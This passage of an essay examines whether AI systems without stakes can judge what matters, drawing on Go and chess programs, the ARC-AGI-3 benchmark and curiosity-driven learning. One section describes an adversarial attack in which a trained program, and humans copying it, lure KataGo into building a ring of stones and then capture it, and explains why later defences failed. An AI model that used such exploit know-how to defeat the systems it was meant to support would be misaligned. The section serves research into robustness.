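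Some of the difference between grandmasters' moves and AlphaZero's may come from the conditions they play under rather than from people overlooking things. A grandmaster gets tired, has limited time and plays against humans who make mistakes, so it can be sensible to simplify a winning position, or to complicate a drawn one in the hope of an error. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as good as itself, with no penalty for slow wins. So when the two disagree about a move, the grandmaster may be right about what matters in a human tournament.

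### How professional Go changed

The effect on Go players is easier to measure because there is far more data. Shin and colleagues examined over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to compare the winning chances after each human move with the chances after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves improved little over the first 66 years, then rose sharply after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

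Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterward, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

Professionals seem to have learned something general about what to look for, because memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain several of Shin and colleagues' results. Human moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice, as about 60 per cent did. Moves also improved after move 20, when positions are nearly always new, and immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations.

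However, KataGo is one of the programs that influenced human play, and it was also used to measure whether play improved. A player who copies its choice of moves will tend to score well even where those moves are mistakes. The comparison between periods also can't rule out other causes.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Roughly, tension is high when one move could change the fate of several groups and areas at once. To calculate it, they made small changes to a position, recorded which parts of the board KataGo then evaluated differently, and combined these dependencies into a single number. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than they used to, as the programs do. Better play in general doesn't explain this, because tension falls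 as amateurs become stronger.

In their data the change began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Programs such as Crazy Stone, which searched by playing out many possible games, were improving then but were still weaker than professionals. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The dates are approximate because each four-year period has only about 150 games, but they make it doubtful that AlphaGo started the trend.

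Cerioli and colleagues also cite research linking AI use in board games to play that converges on fewer patterns. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, since players can abandon old sequences early and still develop similar new habits. If so, professionals have partly replaced one inherited sense of what matters with another that comes from machines.

This history poses a problem for the competence claim. Professionals had prize money and reputations at stake throughout those 66 years, yet they missed many of the improvements they later adopted from programs. The stakes may have made them more cautious, since a player who tries an untested move in a title match risks losing the title.

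### A ring of stones

The evidence so far suggests that a program with nothing at stake can judge unprecedented positions very well. In 2022, however, researchers found positions that KataGo judges very badly but beginners can learn to handle.

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, so it got better at exploiting this one opponent instead of learning good Go in general. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

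The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo tried 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it tried ten million per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor player, and human amateurs beat it.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. While KataGo treats the ring as safe, the attacker surrounds it from the outside and then captures the whole ring at once. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

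A person can carry out this plan without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have used the same method against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

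These programs had played millions of games against themselves, and people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Such rings seldom come up when both players are trying to play well. A program that only plays against itself learns what matters in the games it produces, and those games are its precedent. Like human precedent, it can run out when an opponent leads the program into positions unlike those in its own games.

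### Why the defences failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to give the program the missing experience by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that tried only 32 continuations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47 per cent of its games even when KataGo tried 4,096 continuations per move. The attacker still used a ring, but with a slightly different shape.

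In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including this one on later versions of KataGo. For the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers replaced the usual kind of network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. They trained an attacker specifically to beat each defended program.

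| Defence | Games won by an attacker when the defended program used 65,536 tries per move |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program used 512 tries per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. However, that attacker had needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, and another attacker succeeded even against long searches.

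An attacker also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rules then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. This worked in 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 tries per move, but less often when it searched for longer.

The vision transformer was meant to test a suggestion by KataGo's developer. He thought the usual network might learn to check whether a group is safe by looking at one small area after another, a method that could break down on a large ring. Since the transformer had the same weakness, the usual network's design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only meets opponents that play the same way gains little by exploring situations that both misjudge. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting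 the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

Tseng and colleagues' tests cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024, so they don't show how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 would resist a newly trained attacker. The earlier results are a reason for caution, because a program that withstands all known attacks can still lose to a new one.

This is the closest the evidence from Go comes to supporting the competence claim. KataGo misjudged what mattered when its own precedent ran out, whereas amateurs coped with an opponent that was new to them as well. But stakes seem unlikely to explain the difference, because an amateur playing a casual game online has almost nothing to lose. The amateur does have a general idea of what it means to be surrounded, which applies to a ring as well as to any other shape.

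KataGo also improved without any change in its stakes. A few practice positions protected it against the known attack, and longer searches made it lose less often. This suggests that it lacked a capability. More practice helped only partly, because each variation of the ring was almost a new problem for KataGo, while people find the variations about equally easy to deal with. None of these experiments tests whether people generalise better because they are living beings with something to lose, since people differ from the programs in many other ways.

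### Who decides what counts as winning?

Before training the attacker that used the ring, Wang and colleagues had trained one with a cruder trick. It secured a small corner and scattered a few hopeless stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. But KataGo used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are commonly used in computer Go because they don't require such agreement. Under these rules, an area that still contains enemy stones doesn't count for either side, so KataGo lost. Playing without search, it lost 99.9 per cent of games this way.

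KataGo made a mistake under the rules it was trained on, but it had won under the usual human convention. Skill at Go cannot settle whether the rules or the convention should count, because that depends on what people want from the game. Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome.

A defender of the stakes argument could object that in every success described above, people had already decided what was relevant. Go is a perfect example of what Jaeger and colleagues call a small world, because people invented the board, decided which moves are legal and defined what it means to win. On this view, AlphaZero only searched, very efficiently, for what followed from those decisions.

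It is hard to work out what helps a player win at chess, because the rules don't cover space, active pieces or when a pawn move next to the king is a weakness. People took centuries to do it, and their conclusions were good enough to teach but wrong in places. AlphaZero didn't choose to care about winning, but it had to work out what was relevant to winning without using those conclusions. Human players didn't choose the rules of chess either, and we still credit them with judgment of their own.

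A system without stakes can discover what serves a goal people give it, sometimes better than people with a great deal to lose. So the argument goes too far if it implies that such a system can only repeat what people have already found relevant. This doesn't affect the constitutive claim, since move 37 could matter to Lee and to the more than 200 million people who watched the match without mattering to AlphaGo.

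Go and chess also provide feedback that is rare elsewhere. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess and learn for certain who had won each one. Doctors couldn't run 44 million trials to find the best bone treatment for children raised on Mars, and even if they could, people would have to agree on what counts as a good result. A game that doesn't state its goal is a harder test than chess, because the player first has to find out what winning means.

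## Unfamiliar games with no stated goal: ARC-AGI-3

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a single move shifts a blue shape three cells to the left and an orange shape three cells to the right. Nothing on the screen explains why, or what the player should do about it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public competitions in machine reasoning, released the 135 games in March 2026 to test whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it.

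Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, plus an undo key, and may be able to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Unlike AlphaZero, the player also has to find out what counts as winning, which makes each game a small novel domain.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test. It defines this as identifying interesting or desirable future states without instructions, based on the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the foundation's prompt supplies the drive by telling every model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. If the models had to supply that drive themselves, the games would come close to testing what the stakes argument says a machine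 lacks. A model still has to infer what winning consists of, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that it can see which level it is on, so it can tell at once when it has completed one.

### How the designers tried to keep precedent out

The earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks were static puzzles on coloured grids. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning contained the labels green for 3 and magenta for 6. These match the benchmark's own colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained many ARC puzzles.

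The designers of the new games excluded numbers, letters, pictures of recognisable things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They named the games with four-character codes because a descriptive title could reveal the goal. They left in what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, collide, fall and bounce, and that some pursue goals.

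Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. As a practical check, the designers compared the lengths of programs that solve the games. Two games A and B are probably too similar if

length(P_AB) ≤ ½ · [length(P_A) + length(P_B)]

where P_A and P_B each solve one game and P_AB is a single program that solves both. Suppose each game takes 200 lines on its own. If 200 lines are enough for the pair, a program that can play one can nearly play the other. If the pair takes 380 lines, the games have little in common. This check catches two versions of the same game, but it cannot detect that a game's central idea is familiar from somewhere else.

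The foundation published only 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on 55 others and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It calls the 55 used for commercial models semi-private because the companies' servers process them and might leak them. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. A model may therefore know the format, but nobody has published an account of what matters in the games that determine its official score.

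### A score made of moves

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The score for a level compares the AI's moves with a person's:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves a typical successful player needed on a first attempt, and a is the number the AI needed. If the person took 10 moves and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25 per cent. At 100 moves it would score 1 per cent, but the foundation stops official runs at about five times the human number, so the lowest score for a finished level is roughly 4 per cent. Later levels count for more, and using fewer moves than the person earns at most a small bonus.

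The percentages are therefore easy to misread. A model that scores 10 per cent may have finished far more than a tenth of the levels, but inefficiently. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Because only moves count, a model can reason at length between them without losing points.

### From under 1 per cent to 62.7

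No model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a best score of 30.16 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for one model.

| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
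| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a scoring rule that the foundation revised in April. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent under the original rule, which compared models with the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

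Some models that scored low in spring understood a good deal about how a game worked. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 derived the mirror rule behind the blue and orange shapes by the fifth frame. It did well on early levels but "still committed to a wrong sub-goal". A model that works out the rules and then pursues the wrong goal has misjudged what is relevant, so the games test more than the ability to read the grid.

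The jump in July may partly reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the tasks themselves. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Two puzzles are thin evidence, but if he is right, Opus 5 had some precedent for ARC-AGI-3 even though every private game was new to it.

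### How much the model could remember

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. In July OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on every move. OpenAI turned on two general settings. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

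The foundation had reason to be wary of software that helps a model play. The people who build such a harness can put their own understanding of the games into it, and the score then partly measures their judgment. In an earlier trial, a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that companies are then not competing on quite equal terms.

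ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward, and it scored 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, and it scored 99.9 per cent. Both scores come from the same round of tests, so the difference is due mainly to memory and does not measure progress over time. The adapter mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when ARC Prize set the effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gain is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

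A model in the Standard harness has to choose what to write down, so its notes record what it treats as relevant. In one note, Astra reduced the grid's 4,096 cells to the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing, and the fact that it was carrying nothing.

Selecting the right facts helps little if the model later loses them. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, examined Astra's runs on the public games. With the Standard harness, Astra later drifted away from 55 of 221 rules it had correctly recognised, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter. It finished 12 of the 25 games with the Standard harness and all 25 with the adapter. The adapter runs left far less readable reasoning, so the forgotten-rule counts are only roughly comparable. But better memory turned many failures into successes without giving the model any stake in the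 outcome, as the missing-capability explanation predicts.

### What people say while they play

Scores don't show how a player works out what matters, so Liu and colleagues paid people to play the public games while thinking aloud. An on-screen reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. They analysed 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people and compared them with 250 published model runs, 150 of which used a harness.

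The researchers catalogued 354 rules built into the games and added code that detected when each rule first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts and estimated when each player had understood the rule. They checked 100 of these estimates and agreed with 97.

| | People | Models with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that drew an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Rules recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
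| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |

The model figures cover only the 119 successful runs with three of the harnesses, except for the range for early recognition of rules. That range covers five systems that used those harnesses. Across all ten model set-ups, early recognition ranged from 5.6 to 13.2 per cent.

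*ARC-AGI-3* says that models' reasoning is tied to what they know, while people's reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a domain. But people in the study also drew on what they knew. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. Models compared one game to peg solitaire and another to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. The designers had left out objects such as keys and flowers, but they could not avoid every idea that people have already had.

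Players sometimes recognised a goal before reaching it. In a maze with guards and patrols, a participant correctly identified a green spot as the goal and headed for it. Models anticipated rules like this somewhat more often than people did. They may have inferred more from the opening picture, but the public games had been online for months, so some models' training data could also have included descriptions of them. Liu and colleagues caution that recognising a rule early does not establish that a model memorised the game.

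The largest difference in the table is in exploration. People tried things just to see what would happen more often than models did. One person clicked on unfamiliar purple objects and tried jumping another piece over them before having any theory about them. When models did not know the goal, they had candidate goals in mind in 79 of 83 recorded cases, compared with 36 of 57 for people.

The participants may have had reasons to run idle experiments other than curiosity or the kind of drive that the stakes argument has in mind. Their instructions said that detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly, and they received extra pay for extra time. The classification also differs between the groups, because 35.5 per cent of the models' information-seeking actions fell into a mixed category that contains almost none of the human ones. Programs can also explore without a theory. The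 winner of a 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many as it could. Its method is related to the curiosity rewards that other researchers have built into programs. It scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games, mostly by searching widely enough to find solutions by chance.

The study includes only people who finished, which limits what it can establish about relevance because it leaves out anyone who pursued the wrong goal and gave up. Its evidence of human reasoning comes from what people happened to say aloud, while the models left written reasoning, code and notes. This may be why the researchers found 593 mistaken conclusions about the rules in the successful model runs and only 15 in the human ones. The model systems also had different budgets, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, including for some systems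 it powered.

### Finding a goal that someone else has hidden

Between March and September, the best score under the Standard harness rose from 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent, though the models had nothing to gain from winning at either date. If a lack of stakes had caused their failure to find the goal of an unfamiliar game, they should have kept failing. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even once they could finish the games.

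The models could work out goals that nobody had stated. In the game with the blue and orange shapes, an agent based on Claude wrote that the goal was unknown. It considered lining a shape up with a target or fitting it into a template, then used the game's responses to identify what completed the level. This counts against Jaeger's view that algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined problems, unless having a hidden answer is enough to make a problem well-defined.

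A defender of the competence claim can reply that the games did have a hidden answer. A designer had written each winning condition into the program, drawing on ideas people share about objects, space and motion. When too few testers finished a game, the designers studied recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised the game. They repeated this until the clues made sense to people with no training. The games were therefore built to fit human expectations, which also appear throughout the text that models learn from. On this reading, ARC-AGI-3 puts very familiar kinds of goals in unfamiliar settings.

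This reply seems right, but it also applies to the human players, who used the same expectations to look for what a designer had in mind. Their own stake was a fee of $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they solved, which didn't help them work out where a shape should go. A few testers, apparently because they had misunderstood the payments, rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones to attempt more of the easy ones. The foundation left their sessions out of its analysis.

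So neither people nor models had to decide for themselves which goals were worth pursuing. A player who kept the blue and orange shapes apart because it looked better would score zero if the designer wanted them together. Despite the foundation's definition of goal-setting, the games reward only finding the intended goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. On Mars, a model with Astra's abilities might use a few well-chosen tests to work out why the child limps, but there is no stored winning condition that defines what "healthy" should mean for that child.

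Liu and colleagues propose games that would separate some of these explanations. In one kind, the rules would contradict familiar expectations, so a player who relied on those expectations would go wrong. In another, the designers would write only simple local rules, and players would have to discover useful effects that nobody had planned. If people succeeded at such games and models with good memory failed, inherited expectations would be a more likely cause than forgetting. Connecting the difference with stakes would take a further experiment, because people also bring bodies and years of handling objects to a game.

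## Artificial curiosity, novelty search and learned models of interestingness

Some human players of ARC-AGI-3 explored without a theory, and programmers can get a machine to do the same by giving it an intrinsic reward. This is a training signal that the program computes from its own surprise, progress or novelty instead of from success at an outside task. The program doesn't need human precedent, because it can compute this signal in places where no human has ever been. It doesn't need stakes either, because nothing bad happens to it if this reward stays low.

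Intrinsic rewards therefore bear directly on the competence claim. If a formula can pick out what deserves attention in an unfamiliar environment, a system with nothing at stake can make at least some of the relevance judgments that are supposed to require stakes.

### Going where no robot has been

The simplest approach is to reward a program for doing something it hasn't done before. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed for evolving programs by trial and error, the computer keeps a record of behaviours and scores each new one by its average distance from the most similar ones on record:

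novelty(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, y₁ to yₖ are its k nearest neighbours in the record, and d measures how much two behaviours differ. The highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation, which inherits their settings with small random changes.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this by evolving simulated robots in a maze. They compared novelty search with a direct search, which scored robots higher the closer they got to the goal. The maze was deceptive, because the corridors that led straight towards the goal were dead ends and the real route began by leading away from it. In the direct search, a robot at the end of a dead end scored well and any descendant that turned back scored worse, so the search usually got stuck. Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded robots for stopping in new places, so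 robots earned very little for stopping in the dead ends once many others had done so. Novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, and the direct search in 3 of 40.

The maze's walls helped novelty search a great deal. A closed maze has a limited number of places to stop, so robots that keep finding new ones will probably reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could also score well by wandering ever further into the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely succeeded. The formula rewards reaching a new spot in that empty space as much as reaching an unexplored corridor.

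Someone also has to choose d, so even this signal contains a human judgment about which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which is a sensible choice for a maze. If they had counted left turns instead, the search would have produced robots with every possible number of left turns, and most of them would have made little progress through the maze. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out more generally that when there are more possible things than a program could ever encounter, what counts as novel depends entirely on how someone groups them.

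### Rewarding surprise

A program can learn for itself what is unfamiliar if it tries to predict what it will see next and earns a reward when it gets this wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this reward:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

In this formula, x is the image the program currently receives, a is the action it takes and x′ is the next image. A network φ condenses x′ into a short list of numbers, f is the program's prediction of that list, and the reward r is the squared distance between the two. Training makes rewarded actions more likely. As the program explores a place, its predictions there improve and the reward shrinks, so it gets more reward by going elsewhere.

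Burda and colleagues trained programs to look for surprises in 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros., without using the score. The programs still collected more points than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a program discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so the program scored points as a by-product of looking for surprises.

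The researchers also concealed when a game had ended, since a program can do well at some games just by trying to make them last. Losing the last life then only returned the program to the start. It still learned to avoid dying, because it had seen the start so often that it could predict everything there. This might look like self-preservation, but the same reward would have encouraged dying if each death had led somewhere new.

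Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a related reward for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for such programs. The reward was the program's error in predicting the output of a second network whose settings were random and never changed. The error was small only for pictures similar to those the program had already seen, so a large error meant that it had reached somewhere unfamiliar. With this reward added to the game's own score, the program outscored the average human player without using any recordings of people playing.

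These successes depend partly on the games' designers. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so looking for novelty often raises the score. It doesn't always, and the curious programs did badly in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The reward formula contains no human judgment about Super Mario Bros., but the game does, because its designers put the secret rooms where a curious player would find them.

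### The random television screen

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewards of this kind in the early 1990s, described how a curious program can get stuck watching white noise on a television. Every picture is new and unpredictable, so the program keeps earning rewards and can watch forever without learning anything.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wanted a program to pay attention to what it can control and what can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but to ignore things like leaves moving in a breeze. They trained a network to compare the pictures before and after an action and infer which action the program had taken. The leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. The program then earns a reward only for failing to predict the features that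 this network represents.

This filter resembles the idea that things are relevant to an organism only through what they mean for it, although the program has no survival to protect. The filter is also narrower than Pathak and colleagues intended. A car coming round the corner doesn't reveal which way the program has just stepped, so the network may ignore the car too. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss important things the program cannot immediately affect.

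They also found a way to defeat the filter. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the goal, programs without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the program an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the program's own actions now caused the noise, the filter let it through. Learning became drastically slower, although some programs still reached the goal consistently after long training.

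Having something to lose might not have prevented this. A gambler can lose a month's rent to a slot machine and keep watching the reels, though the comparison is imperfect because slot machines sometimes pay out.

### Rewarding progress

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward errors that get smaller over time. The reward is then the learner's progress:

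r = e(before) − e(after)

where e is the prediction error before and after the program has learned from what it saw. Noise produces large errors, but they don't shrink.

An example with three screens shows the difference. Each screen has 200 pixels, which are either black (0) or white (1). The program already knows the first screen perfectly. The second shows a fixed pattern that it is still learning, and the third shows random noise. Its best prediction for the noise is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 however long it practises. The errors for the second screen are made up.

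| | Known screen | Pattern it is learning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error now | 0 | 5.0 | 7.07 |
| Error after one more lesson | 0 | 4.6 | 7.07 |
| Error that will always remain | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| **Reward for surprise** | 0 | 5.0 | 7.07 |
| **Reward for progress** | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Reward for error it can still remove** | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

A program that earns its reward for surprise will watch the noise. Either of the other rewards will send it to the pattern.

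In practice, progress is hard to measure. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) put a program on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same 200-pixel picture, and the other half showed fresh noise on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the program predicted the fixed pictures.

| What earned the program a reward | Average error on the fixed pictures |
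|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Cells it had seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Progress after one lesson | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error it could still remove | 1.86 |

The program that looked for surprises spent nearly all its time with the noise and ended up predicting the fixed pictures no better than guessing 0.5 for every pixel. Rewarding progress after one lesson worked much better but was still worse than moving at random, according to Bhaskara and Wang because a single measurement is unreliable. The most successful reward used a second network that learned how much error would remain at each cell, which is easier than learning the picture itself. The network's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true value after about 400 steps.

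This world is small and artificial, and random movement does well in it because no walls block the way. But the program learned to ignore noise without a human telling it which cells were noisy and without having anything at stake, so the trap came from a missing capability.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turned the idea of progress into a general theory of what makes something interesting. Suppose a learner has to store everything it has seen in as few bits as possible:

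progress = L(before) − L(after), where L = bits for the learner's model + bits for the data given that model

A learner needs a lot of space to store a page listing 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, until the learner realises that these are the squares and can replace the page with one short rule. On this theory, the page is interesting while the learner is discovering the rule and boring afterwards. A page of random digits is never interesting, because no rule makes it shorter. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains what attracts infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians.

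A learner can only calculate this progress after doing the work, but it must choose what to work on beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore examined whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove that, for an idealised learner that looks for ever shorter descriptions, expected further progress falls exponentially with the time since its last breakthrough. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer program showed the same pattern. This gives a learner a reason to stay with a problem on which it has recently made progress and to leave one on which it hasn't, even if nobody has worked on either. The result concerns averages, so a learner may still make progress on a particular problem after a long standstill.

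A program can still make progress on things that aren't worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. It can learn each arrangement, so it gets a reward every time, and it never runs out of new arrangements.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting. They call a language model used this way a model of interestingness, and argue that training on human writing has already taught it what people find interesting.

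They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. There were 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks stood for things far beyond the program's ability, and the researchers simply counted every attempt at them as a failure. The program practised each task with a probability proportional to

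weight = learning progress × (1 if the task is interesting, 0.001 if it is boring)

Learning progress here is the difference between the program's recent success rate and a slower-moving average, with extra weight for tasks at which it rarely succeeds. A fall in the success rate counts as well as a rise, so the program also returns to tasks it is getting worse at. GPT-3, the language model in this experiment, took as input the tasks the program already did well and classified which others were interesting.

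| How the program chose what to practise | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 82 | 14 | 78% |

A task counts as learned if the program succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone worked much better than choosing at random because it avoided the impossible tasks, but the program spent much of its time on repetitions. With GPT-3 as the judge, the program learned more of the boring tasks as well, probably because collecting seven pieces of wood takes mostly the same skills as collecting one.

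The approach also worked in two other environments. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the program learned 8 tasks with a language model's help, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with random choice. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 made up the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the program had completed them. The program learned 13 tasks this way, against 2 and 0 with the other two methods, although each method used only the tasks it had generated.

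In Crafter, however, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could apply a human distinction in a game about as well as a judge that knew the researchers' labels. It doesn't show that GPT-3 could find out what matters where people have no opinion yet. Whether a task is interesting also depends on the player's purpose. Players often have to repeat a simple task before they can build something more advanced, so a player may have a good reason to collect seven pieces of wood.

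Zhang and colleagues also removed survival from Crafter. They took out the enemies and the need to find food, along with the tasks of sleeping and planting, so that the program could concentrate on gathering and making things. This was reasonable for their purposes, but according to the stakes argument, survival is what should make some tasks matter more than others. A hungry player has a reason to leave the wood alone and look for food, without asking a language model. OMNI therefore doesn't test whether needs would have made the language model's judgments unnecessary. Researchers have tested this by building learners with needs.

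### A judge that checks its own inventions

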